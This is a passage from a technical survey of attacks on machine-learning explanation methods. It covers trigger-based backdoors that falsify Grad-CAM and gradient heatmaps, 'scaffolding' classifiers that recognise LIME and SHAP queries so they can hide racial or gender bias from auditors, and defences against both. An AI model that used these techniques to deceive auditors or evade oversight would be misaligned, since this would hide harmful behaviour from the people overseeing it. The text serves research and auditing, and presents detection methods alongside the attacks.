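Researchers have contested this check. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that fine-tuning can change which real images activate a unit most strongly. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* reports changing the real and synthetic images together in AlexNet, an older classifier, with little loss of accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues object that the second attack preserves only the network's overall performance. If different real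 images now activate a unit most strongly, the unit's function may have changed, and the new images may describe it correctly.

Feature visualisations can mislead even when no one has manipulated them. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that photographs of a class produced in an unmodified Inception-V1 with those produced by the visualisation for that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They also proved that knowing which inputs give a neural network's highest and lowest outputs is not, in general, enough to predict its output for other inputs.

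### Which explanations held up

These attacks manipulate the gradient at a record, the attention weights, the local minimum that a counterfactual search reaches, or the response to synthetic images, none of which the model's predictions determine. The explanations that resisted best depend more on how the model's output changes between distant inputs, or on its response to real data. Integrated gradients exposed the gender pronouns that plain gradients and SmoothGrad missed, and photographs exposed the rifle feature.

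Neither result shows what would happen if a manipulator targeted that particular method. Anders and colleagues did target integrated gradients, and manipulated them with little loss of accuracy. Slack and colleagues tested the noisy counterfactual search harder by training their model against it, and they report similar results on German Credit.

Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different from each other as possible. They expect a façade not to affect LIME and SHAP, since neither needs gradients, but they did not test this. They also leave open whether one model could fool every method at once. Dimanov and colleagues came closest to showing this, with a model for which six methods all rated sex as unimportant. However, the replication by Begley and colleagues suggests that the six methods may have agreed because the model had stopped using sex and started using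 marital status instead.

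## Manipulated explanations that appear only when a trigger is present

Most of the manipulations described so far affect every input, so an auditor can find them with any test that is sensitive enough. A model can instead behave normally and give normal explanations unless an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. The small change $\delta$ that Slack and colleagues added to favoured applicants' records worked similarly.

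An ordinary backdoor changes only the prediction. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and labels them all as one class. The network learns to associate the patch with that class and handles other images normally. Heatmaps tend to expose such a backdoor because they highlight the patch, which is the reason for the prediction. Backdoors can also show in the explanations that language models write for their own answers. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) reports that adding the trigger word "random" to film reviews lowered the average clarity score of a backdoored model's explanations from 4.07 to 2.16, and their average relevance score from 4.48 to 2.01. An attacker who also controls the explanation can remove these clues.

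### A sticker that changes the heatmap

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, built a backdoor for Grad-CAM by adding parts to VGG-16. The first part is a single convolutional filter that detects a small black-and-white smiley. Its weights copy the smiley, and its output is zero unless the image contains it. The network multiplies this output by a very large constant and writes it into an extra feature map in the last convolutional layer.

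Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its gradient, so the extra map also needs a large gradient, but it must not disturb the predictions. Viering and colleagues therefore added the following function of the extra map's values $v_i$ to the score of every class:

$$G(v) = \epsilon\,\Big(c\sum_i v_i \bmod 1\Big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 10{,}000$, this is a sawtooth that never rises above 0.01 but has a slope of 100 almost everywhere. When a smiley is present, the extra map dominates the heatmap, so the heatmap highlights the smiley regardless of what the network based its prediction on.

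The backdoored network and the original both classified 71.592% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. When Viering and colleagues pasted three smileys into each image, both networks scored 69.048%. The backdoored network's heatmaps matched the original's on clean images and almost exactly matched the attacker's target on images with smileys.

An auditor could remove this backdoor without knowing the trigger. The sawtooth adds the same amount to every logit, so it cancels if the auditor explains the difference between two logits. Viering and colleagues acknowledge that the added parts are also visible to anyone who inspects the architecture, but they expect that an attacker could hide similar behaviour in the spare capacity of an unmodified network.

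### Three variants trained into the weights

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, the 2023 conference version of their *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, did this by fine-tuning. They started from a trained network with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{orig}}$ and used equal numbers of clean and triggered images. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

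$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta),\,r_x\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $h(x;\theta)$ is the model's current attribution map and $r_x$ is the target explanation for that image. The function $\mathrm{dsim}$ measures how different the two maps are, either by the mean squared error or by a measure based on SSIM. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the label and the map.

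For a clean image, $y$ is the correct label and $r_x$ is the original model's own map, $h(x;\theta_{\mathrm{orig}})$. The loss therefore penalises any change in the explanations that an auditor would see on ordinary data. Heo and colleagues had no such term, because they wanted the maps to change everywhere. The attacker has three main choices for the triggered images:

| Variant | Label for triggered images | Target explanation for triggered images |
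|---|---|---|
| False explanation only | Correct class | A map the attacker chooses |
| Red herring | A class the attacker chooses | A map the attacker chooses |
| Full disguise | A class the attacker chooses | The original model's map of the same image without the trigger |

The first variant misleads someone who wants to know why the classifier made a correct prediction. In a red-herring attack, the prediction is wrong and the false map draws the analyst's attention away from the trigger. The map can highlight a harmless part of the input, or look so random that the analyst blames the explanation method. In a full-disguise attack, the prediction is wrong but the map looks normal. In one example, the classifier labels a photograph of a dog with the trigger in the corner as "automobile", while the map still highlights the dog's head.

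### Results on small photographs

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet20 that classified 91.9% of the test images correctly. The trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square with a black border, placed in the bottom right corner of the 32-by-32-pixel image, where it covered 1.6% of the area. For red herring and full disguise, the attacker's class was "automobile", and the attack success rate is the share of images from the other nine classes that the model classified as automobiles when the trigger was present.

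Noppel and colleagues attacked input gradients, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which is similar to Grad-CAM but weights the feature maps by LRP scores. The table gives the results for training with the mean squared error. In the first two variants, the false map was a bright square. Each distance is between the model's map and its target, after both are standardised. For Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, identical maps have a distance of 0 and unrelated maps about 2.

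| Variant and method | Accuracy, clean (%) | With trigger (%) | Map distance, clean | Map distance, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False explanation, gradient | 91.7 | 81.6 correct | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| False explanation, Grad-CAM | 91.6 | 89.3 correct | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| False explanation, Relevance-CAM | 91.3 | 88.8 correct | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Red herring, gradient | 91.7 | 100 success | 0.50 | 0.03 |
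| Red herring, Grad-CAM | 91.7 | 100 success | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Red herring, Relevance-CAM | 91.7 | 100 success | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Full disguise, gradient | 91.6 | 100 success | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Full disguise, Grad-CAM | 91.3 | 99.9 success | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Full disguise, Relevance-CAM | 90.9 | 99.8 success | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one point. The attack worked least well on plain gradients. When it changed only the explanation, the trigger lowered the accuracy of the model trained to fool gradients by about 10 points, compared with two or three for the other methods. That model's maps of clean images also differed most from the original model's maps, and an auditor who had kept the original model might notice the difference. Noppel and colleagues point out that gradient maps consist of scattered bright dots, so it is hard to make them highlight a large, continuous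 region.

Some attacks matched their targets less closely than others. One red-herring attack was meant to invert the original map, making bright regions dark and dark regions bright. It changed the predictions at least 99.4% of the time, but its maps of triggered images were 1.0 to 1.2 away from the target, compared with 0.03 for the square.

One model can hold several backdoors. Noppel and colleagues trained a network with four triggers (a pink square, a green triangle, a red circle and a blue cross), each of which made the heatmap show that trigger's shape. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 91%. The three attack variants also worked on German traffic signs, where the red-herring and full-disguise attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of triggered images. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, reproduced all three variants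 on both data sets.

Heo and colleagues had fooled SmoothGrad only indirectly, with a large loss of accuracy. Noppel and colleagues first applied SmoothGrad, with 50 noisy copies per image, to a red-herring model trained against plain gradients, and the false maps became only slightly less exact. When they then targeted SmoothGrad directly by including it in the loss, the false maps matched the target very closely, at a distance of 0.01, and clean accuracy fell by two to three points.

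### Defences that rely on the heatmap

Two existing defences use Grad-CAM to find triggers, so full disguise undermines both. SentiNet cuts out the region that the heatmap highlights and pastes it onto clean images. If the pasted region also changes the predictions for those images, it probably contains a trigger. The overlap between the highlighted region and the trigger was 0.71 with an ordinary backdoor and below 0.01 with full disguise. A simple classifier could tell triggered from clean inputs with at least 99% accuracy for an ordinary backdoor, but at most 65% for full disguise (guessing would give 50%).

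Februus, the other defence, removes the highlighted region and fills the gap with generated content. This reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%. The full-disguise backdoor still succeeded 99.9% of the time, because Februus removed a harmless part of the picture and left the trigger in place.

Adding random noise to every input to try to damage the trigger did not help either. The model's accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack success rate held until the noise was ten times as strong.

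### Malware that looks like an ordinary app

A malware detector is a more realistic target, because the person who benefits from the backdoor also writes the inputs. Noppel and colleagues used a neural network that classifies Android apps by features such as the permissions they request, the system functions they call and the web addresses in their code. Their data contained 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the network on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016.

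The trigger was a set of ten web addresses that were rare in the training data. A malware author can add addresses to an app without affecting how it works, and the addresses need not exist, because the detector analyzes the code without running it. The target explanation consisted of the ten features most common in harmless apps, which is the number of features Noppel and colleagues think an analyst can easily check. They chose a red herring because full disguise would be pointless here, since the explanation would still list the malicious features of an app that passed as harmless.

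With the trigger, the model classified every malicious app as harmless, and on average 99.9% of the ten top-ranked features were the ones the attacker wanted. Without the trigger, 88% of the top ten features were the same as in the original model.

The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also hardly changed on clean apps, going from 0.679 to 0.672. But recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector catches, rose from 70% to 81%, while precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 66% to 57%. For every 100 malicious apps in the data, false alarms rose from roughly 36 to 60. Noppel and colleagues say that the new models favour harmless verdicts, but these figures suggest the reverse for clean apps. The figures are averages over ten runs that varied considerably. Even so, someone who knew the original detector might notice the extra false alarms,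 though not from the F1 score alone.

### Photo filters as triggers

In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2022) chose triggers that occur naturally and so look less suspicious than a white square in the corner of a picture. For photographs of birds they used "Nashville", a popular photo filter, and for chest X-rays they used Moiré patterns, the wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen. Their attack changes only the explanation, and its training loss has the same basic structure as that of Noppel and colleagues. The loss keeps the explanation maps of clean images close to the original ones, while for triggered images it either moves the highlighted area to the edge of the picture or suppresses the pixels that originally mattered most.

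On a ResNet50 trained to recognise birds, the attack that pushes the Grad-CAM map to the edge succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images, and 99.8% of the maps for clean images counted as correct. Accuracy on clean images was 82.3%, slightly above the original 81.7%. Plain gradients were again harder to fool. The same attack succeeded on only 43.5% of triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean ones by four points. Fang and Choromanska set a separate threshold for success for each network and method, so the rates are only roughly comparable. They also trained single networks that fooled Grad-CAM, gradients and VisualBackProp at once.

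A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary values in a table. In one example, a small network predicts whether credit-card customers will default. On normal records, the explanation gives the most weight to the credit limit and the payment history. When education and marital status are both recorded as unknown, the explanation gives the most weight to sex.

Fang and Choromanska then applied four existing backdoor defences and concluded that none was effective. Their results are more mixed than that:

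- Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that would push images of every kind into one class. It flagged none of the networks, because these triggers do not change the predicted class.
- Activation Clustering sorts inputs into two groups by the activations in the last hidden layer. In 6 of 24 attacked networks it separated clean from triggered images with less than 5% error, and in 13 the error was above 30%. All six networks had learned to falsify Grad-CAM, either alone or together with the other methods. The defence requires access to the attacker's training data, which an auditor seldom has. Some of the separation may also come from the filter, which alters the picture whether or not the network has a backdoor.
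- Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, in case the backdoor depends on them. The edge attacks stayed effective until accuracy dropped, and some of the other attacks became more effective.
- Denoising smooths each image before the network sees it. It did not remove the photo filter, but it weakened most of the attacks on X-rays.

The table shows how denoising affected the X-ray networks. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with a disease than to a random patient without it, averaged here over 14 chest diseases.

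| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | AUROC, clean, before | AUROC, clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, to the edge | 83.7 | 17.5 | 0.837 | 0.819 |
| Grad-CAM, top pixels suppressed | 88.0 | 53.8 | 0.828 | 0.810 |
| Gradient, to the edge | 75.0 | 19.6 | 0.822 | 0.809 |
| Gradient, top pixels suppressed | 63.1 | 27.1 | 0.831 | 0.814 |
| VisualBackProp, to the edge | 94.0 | 15.7 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
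| VisualBackProp, top pixels suppressed | 99.2 | 73.7 | 0.836 | 0.810 |

Denoising prevented most of the edge attacks and lowered AUROC by less than 0.02. A hospital might accept that drop, but it would have to suspect a trigger that smoothing can remove.

### Why clean test data cannot reveal the backdoor

An audit on clean data uses only the model's predictions and explanations on ordinary inputs. If a backdoored model gives the same predictions and explanations on those inputs as an honest one, the audit cannot distinguish them, whatever the auditor calculates. A larger clean test set or a better explanation method does not help, because the explanations of clean inputs are not false. Changing an applicant's recorded sex exposes some of the simpler manipulations, but here it shows only how the model treats applicants without the trigger.

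In practice the match is not exact, because fine-tuning slightly changes accuracy and maps. But an auditor would need the original model to detect these changes, and even then could not distinguish them from the effects of harmless further training.

An auditor has almost no chance of guessing a trigger like the patch in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which consists of 16 pixels with three colour values each. Even if each of the 48 values only had to fall in the correct half of its range, a random patch in the right place would set off the backdoor only once in about 280 trillion attempts. Natural triggers are riskier for the attacker. A large collection of bird photographs may well include some with the Nashville filter, and a bank's records may include customers whose education and marital status are unknown. An auditor who generated explanations for those inputs would see the false ones, though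 they might look like isolated oddities.

### What an auditor would need

The most direct evidence is an input that carries the trigger. Auditors are more likely to find one among the inputs a deployed system has received than in a prepared test set. In *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger recommend collecting potentially malicious inputs during operation and regularly retesting the model on them. Operators of the malware detector would keep the apps it passed as harmless and check them later by other means, such as running them in isolation. A lender would log each record exactly as it entered the model, so that the auditor could see any additions.

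Without such inputs, the auditor can inspect the network and search for a trigger. Red herring and full disguise both change the predicted class, so a search that ignores explanations, such as Neural Cleanse, could in principle find them, but Noppel and colleagues tested full disguise only against defences that depend on heatmaps. Such a search misses a backdoor that changes only the explanation, as Fang and Choromanska's results show. The auditor would have to search for patterns that change the heatmap but not the prediction, and many harmless networks also have such patterns, since even small perturbations can alter their heatmaps. Noppel and Wressnegger expect methods for detecting ordinary backdoors to carry over to explanation-aware ones, but they found no study that had examined this in depth.

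An auditor with a trusted copy of the original model could compare the weights. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked networks with their originals and found slight changes in every layer, including the batch normalization layers, which rescale activations. They use this finding to design a repair called channel-wise feature normalization. However, a change in the weights shows only that someone retrained the model, which a developer may have done for good reasons. Training records would be more useful, because an auditor with the data and code can check for triggered examples and for a loss term that includes explanations.

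Making explanations more stable does not protect against all three variants. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that a defence which keeps the map the same when the input changes slightly works against false maps but helps full disguise, where the attacker wants the map to stay the same. Requiring the map to change noticeably whenever the predicted class changes would expose full disguise, but a red herring that replaces the map with a very different one would still pass.

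## Classifiers that recognise the queries of LIME and SHAP

If the auditor uses LIME or SHAP, the method's own queries can serve as a trigger, because many of them do not look like real data. The attacker then does not have to place one in the input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that answer such queries with a different rule from the one they use on real data. The technique, which they called scaffolding, needs no gradients, so it works with any kind of model.

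### A detector and two rules

A scaffolding classifier $e$ combines a biased rule $f$, a harmless-looking rule $\psi$ and a detector that decides which of them answers:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector takes } x \text{ for a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To train the detector, the attacker alters copies of real records the way the explanation method does, labels the originals "real" and the copies "artificial", and fits an ordinary classifier to both. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For LIME, they added random noise to every feature. For SHAP, they replaced a random subset of the features with values from the background data, the centres of ten clusters of records.

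Suppose a lender records only sex (0 for women, 1 for men) and income (0 for low, 1 for high). The biased rule approves anyone whose entry for sex is above 0.5, and the harmless rule approves anyone whose entry for income is above 0.5. A woman with a high income, $(0, 1)$, applies. Her entries are whole numbers, so the detector takes her record for real, and the biased rule rejects her. The auditor then runs LIME, which creates noisy copies of her record. Four of them might be:

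| Copy (sex, income) | Biased rule | Harmless rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1.6) | approve | approve |
| (0.6, 0.4) | approve | reject |
| (−0.6, 1.6) | reject | approve |
| (−0.6, 0.4) | reject | reject |

All four copies are equally far from the original, so LIME weights them equally. If the biased rule classified them, the fitted linear model would have a coefficient of 0.83 for sex and zero for income. But no real record contains an entry such as 0.6, so the detector sends all four copies to the harmless rule, and the coefficients become zero for sex and 0.83 for income. The explanation therefore attributes the rejection to income, which did not affect it.

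### Results on three data sets

Slack and colleagues made the biased rule as extreme as possible by basing it only on the sensitive feature. On COMPAS, which has records of 6,172 defendants, the rule predicted reoffending for every African-American defendant and for no one else. On Communities and Crime it used the racial make-up of each community, and on German Credit the applicant's gender. The harmless rule used one or two random features that the researchers added to the data, except on German Credit, where it used the size of the loan instalments relative to income.

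Both explanation methods ranked the sensitive feature first when they explained the biased rule alone. The table shows how often it still ranked first on test records after the attack, and how often the scaffolding classifier agreed with the biased rule. All figures are percentages.

| Data set | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Agreement, LIME attack | Agreement, SHAP attack |
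|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0 | 16 | 33 | 100 | 91 |
| Communities and Crime | 0 | 0 | 29 | 100 | 75 |
| German Credit | at most 9 | 15 | not tested | 100 | 80 |

The attack on LIME succeeded almost completely, and the classifier still made every biased decision. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and its coefficient for the random feature went from zero to 0.42.

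The attack on SHAP made the classifier less biased in practice. Two unrelated yes-or-no rules agree about half the time by chance, so 75% agreement with the biased rule suggests that the detector sent about half of the real communities to the harmless rule. This figure may vary with the set-up. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack on the same data and found 97 to 99% agreement.

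An auditor who compared the two groups' outcomes on real records would have exposed all of these classifiers, because the biased rule always gives the groups different outcomes. A scaffolding classifier hides its bias only from an auditor who relies on the explanations.

### Why SHAP is harder to fool

SHAP's artificial records look more realistic than LIME's because SHAP adds no noise and only combines values from different records. If the background record in the lending example is a man with a low income, $(1, 0)$, the mixed records are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. People with these values exist, so the detector would classify the records as real, and SHAP would correctly attribute the rejection to sex.

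With more features, some combinations of values become implausible. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a large house with the price of a small one. SHAP's queries are still harder to detect than LIME's. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, the detectors had a balanced accuracy of 99% for LIME and between 71 and 85% for SHAP. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on real records and its accuracy on artificial ones.

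SHAP also has a property called local accuracy, which would limit the attack even with a perfect detector. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual record and its average output for the background data. The biased rule always determines the first of these outputs, because the actual record is real. Suppose that the harmless rule answers every other query, including the background records. If $M$ is the number of features, the score of feature $i$ is then

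$$\phi_i(e) = \phi_i(\psi) + \frac{f(x) - \psi(x)}{M}$$

The second term appears because SHAP switches from the harmless rule to the biased one only when the last unknown feature becomes known, and each feature is last in $1/M$ of the possible orders. SHAP therefore spreads the mismatch between the two rules evenly over all the features. In the lending example, sex would get −0.5 and income 0.5, so even a perfect detector would hide only half of the effect.

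With dozens of features, the sensitive feature's share of the mismatch is small. The attacker still needs the harmless features to score higher than the sensitive one, which is harder with two harmless features than with one. Before the correction for the mismatch, a rule that copies one random yes-or-no feature gives that feature a score of 0.5 in absolute value, while a rule that approves only when two such features differ gives each 0.25. Slack and colleagues also attribute the weaker results with two features to local accuracy.

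### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues then trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and measured each by its F1 score. LIME still ranked race first when the score was below about 0.7, but the attack worked very well above 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45 and worsened gradually as the score rose, and only a very accurate detector hid race from SHAP completely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the original code and obtained nearly the same curves.

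The attacker does not need to know the auditor's exact settings. Attacks on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed the neighbourhood size or the distance measure, and attacks on SHAP still worked when the background data had 5 or 15 clusters instead of 10. The choice of method matters more, since a detector trained on LIME's queries did not protect the classifier from SHAP, and one trained on SHAP's queries had mixed success against LIME.

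Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, trained a single detector on the queries of both LIME and SHAP and applied the attack to security data on phishing sites, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. Their biased models were more realistic than those of Slack and colleagues because they were ordinary trained classifiers (a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and two neural networks) that used the feature to be hidden along with many others.

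Mia and Pritom report that the attack worked on every data set and with every model, and that accuracy stayed close to the original. Their detailed results are for a neural network that flags fraudulent shops, where the hidden feature was whether the site's domain was new. Before the attack, SHAP ranked this feature first for more than 60% of the sites, and LIME consistently ranked it third. Afterwards, SHAP ranked it lower and it disappeared from LIME's top five. An analyst using these explanations to decide whether to take a site down would no longer see one of the main reasons for the warning.

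Attacks that alter single inputs did much worse on the same kinds of data. One left the order of the features almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. Another never succeeded on three of the data sets and succeeded on 8% of the samples from online shops. Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the second attack from its published description, so their version may be weaker than the original.

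Output shuffling is another attack on SHAP, and it needs no detector. The model scores every case without the protected feature, then swaps the scores of closely ranked cases to favour one group. In tests on the phishing data, the mildest version moved the protected feature from second place to the bottom of SHAP's ranking. Two versions that swapped more scores did not hide the feature. The attack therefore seems to hide small biases better than large ones.

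### Changing the probabilities but not the decisions

A scaffolding classifier contains separate parts, which an auditor with white-box access could find. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning a single network. Its attack on LIME, Makrut, exploits the fact that LIME usually explains a model's probabilities, while people receive only its decisions.

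A model might give every man a probability of 1 and every woman a probability of 0, and approve anyone above 0.5. If the owner changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49, every decision stays the same, but the gap that LIME can attribute to sex shrinks from 1 to 0.02. Further training can then give other features a larger effect on the probabilities of LIME's artificial records, which no one uses for decisions. According to Mia and Pritom, the training loss is again the cross-entropy plus a fooling loss, which here measures how far LIME's explanations are from the target.

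Hegde and colleagues used the attack to make the explanations of the whole model uninformative, to hide the features that decided an unfair model's predictions, and to produce a chosen explanation only when a trigger was present. They conclude that users cannot rely on LIME even if they can verify that every answer comes from the model in question.

Mia and Pritom's results suggest that the attack can visibly reduce a classifier's performance. In a network that detects intrusions, Makrut reduced the average importance of failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14, which moved the feature from first place to third. The F1 score fell from 82 to 77, but it hardly changed on the other data sets.

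An auditor can remove this weakness by running LIME on the decisions, coded as 0 and 1. The owner could still change the decisions for artificial records, as a scaffolding classifier does, but the auditor can look for such changes.

### Comparing the answers for real and artificial records

A scaffolding classifier leaves traces in its answers. An honest model usually treats an artificial record much like the real records closest to it, whereas a scaffolding classifier answers the two with different rules. Carmichael and Scheirer use this to detect the attack. Their method needs only the model's decisions and a collection of real records, which the auditor should gather independently. It has four steps:

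1. Send part of the real records to the model and store its decisions.
2. Send the remaining real records, and the artificial records that LIME or SHAP makes from them.
3. For each of these records, find the 15 most similar records from the first step and check whether the model treated them in the same way.
4. Compare the results for the real records with those for the artificial ones.

The third step produces a score between 0 and 1. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the furthest of the 15 neighbours with the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the furthest with the other decision, the score is

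$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

A distance counts as infinite if there is no such neighbour. The score is therefore 1 if all the neighbours received the same decision and 0 if none did. The test statistic in the fourth step is the difference between the areas under the two cumulative distributions of scores, which equals the average score of the real records minus that of the artificial ones. A large positive difference suggests scaffolding.

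| Data set | LIME, no scaffolding | LIME, scaffolding | SHAP, no scaffolding | SHAP, scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 separates the attacks from the other models on all three data sets. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 do, but repeated runs varied by about 0.01 to 0.02. LIME's records are so unlike real data that even a model without scaffolding often treats them differently from their nearest real neighbours. An auditor who expects this attack should therefore test with SHAP's queries.

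Carmichael and Scheirer chose the LIME threshold after seeing the results, so an auditor with a new data set would not know what threshold to use. Their models were also simple handwritten rules. A complicated but honest network might behave more erratically on unusual inputs and cause false alarms.

Carmichael and Scheirer use the same scores to repair explanations. They discard artificial records with low scores, generate replacements, and run LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. On COMPAS and German Credit, the sensitive feature again ranked first. For one of the attacks on Communities and Crime, it rose only to second place in the repaired LIME explanations, although the test still detected the attack.

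A better detector makes this test more sensitive, because more of the artificial records reach the harmless rule and more of the answers conflict with those for similar real records. The attacker would do better to base the harmless rule on a close proxy for race, which would agree with the biased rule for most people and cause few conflicts. The explanation would then name the proxy. Carmichael and Scheirer tested only random features and the size of loan instalments, so it is unclear how well their method would handle a proxy.

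They consider an attacker who notices many similar queries arriving one after another and switches to the harmless rule for all of them. To counter this, they propose mixing the queries about different people and sending them slowly. This is practical because about 1,000 artificial records give a stable result on COMPAS. They did not test an owner who uses the scaffolding only some of the time.

### Making the artificial records realistic

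An auditor can also generate records that the detector cannot tell from real ones. This works only as long as the attacker has no better way of recognising them, so the important results are those for an informed attacker, who trains the detector on records from the auditor's own generator.

Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's random noise with records from a generative adversarial network. One part of this network produces records, and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the second part removes the least realistic records before LIME uses them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compared three generators for both LIME and SHAP, and called the modified methods gLIME and gSHAP. The best generator was TreeEnsemble, which uses decision trees to learn how the values of different features are related.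 They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by averaging over many random combinations of records, without fitting a linear model.

The table gives the percentage of test records for which each method ranked the sensitive feature first. The ordinary attacker trains the detector on the queries of unmodified LIME or SHAP, so it is already informed about those methods.

| Method | COMPAS, ordinary | COMPAS, informed | German, ordinary | German, informed | Communities, ordinary | Communities, informed |
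|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | | 0 | | 0 | | 0 |
| LIME with adversarial network | 99.9 | 84.3 | 60.8 | 28.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| gLIME | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | | 42.6 | | 9.9 | | 18.0 |
| gSHAP | 92.9 | 20.2 | 28.0 | 0 | 23.5 | 0 |
| IME | | 77.0 | | 67.0 | | 7.5 |

gLIME holds up well on COMPAS and German Credit when the attacker has the generator, but gSHAP then does worse than unmodified SHAP on all three data sets. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this is because gLIME's generator produces complete records, while gSHAP still inserts generated values into the applicant's own record, which can create implausible combinations.

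None of the methods reliably put the sensitive feature first on Communities and Crime. Many of its 100 features depend on each other, such as the population shares of different ethnic groups, which must add up to one. If a generator's samples break such a rule, the classifier can tell them from real data. The results are better if the sensitive feature only has to rank in the top ten. With the filtered adversarial network, LIME ranked it there for 83% of the communities, even against an informed attacker, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME.

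The low figures for informed attackers are partly a success for the auditor. If the detector cannot separate real records from generated ones, the classifier also applies the harmless rule to some real people, and for them the explanation is correct. In one set of COMPAS tests, the classifier applied the biased rule to 98% of the real records when its detector was trained on ordinary noise, and to 54% when the detector was trained on TreeEnsemble's records. The second figure fell to 14% when the owner used the biased rule only if the detector was at least 70% sure that a record was real. Realistic sampling therefore forces the owner to discriminate less often or risk discovery.

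The methods also have drawbacks. An auditor needs data to train the generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee access to the training data of sensitive models. They also found that gLIME's explanations of unmanipulated models differed considerably from LIME's. The differences from the original methods were small for gSHAP and the corresponding version of IME.

### Staying close to the record

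SHAP's mixed records become more realistic if the values come from similar people. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, therefore give more weight to background records close to the one they explain. When only the features in $S$ are known, their Neighbourhood SHAP uses

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, f(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S})}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

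where $x^{(i)}_{\bar S}$ are the values that background record $i$ supplies for the unknown features, $D_i$ is their distance from the applicant's own values, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If the data form a ring, for example, combining the coordinates of two distant points can give a point in the empty middle, while combining those of two neighbours gives a point close to the ring. The model still receives the unrealistic queries, but its answers to them count for little. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report that smaller neighbourhoods make the explanations more robust to scaffolding.

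A better detector could still recognise some of the nearby combinations, and the auditor cannot make the neighbourhood as small as they like. All the scores approach zero as $\sigma$ shrinks, but the score of a yes-or-no feature such as sex falls especially fast, because people of the other sex are never very close to the applicant. With sex coded as 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, a person who differs from the applicant only in sex has a weight of $e^{-4}$, about 0.02, compared with 1 for an identical person. A small neighbourhood can therefore make sex look less important than income even in an unmanipulated model.

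Carmichael and Scheirer mention two other ways of keeping the queries realistic. CLIME, a version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues, generates only records that satisfy certain constraints. It weakens the scaffolding attack, but an expert has to write the constraints by hand, and the data must be discrete. EMaP alters records in directions chosen to preserve the shape of the data and also weakens the attack.

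The defence with the strongest theoretical guarantee is knockoff imputation, which Blesch and colleagues developed for SHAP and which Baniecki and Biecek include in their survey. A knockoff $\tilde X$ is an artificial partner for a record $X$. Its defining property implies that one can replace any set of features with their knockoffs without changing the distribution of the data:

$$(X_S, \tilde X_{\bar S}) \;\overset{d}{=}\; X$$

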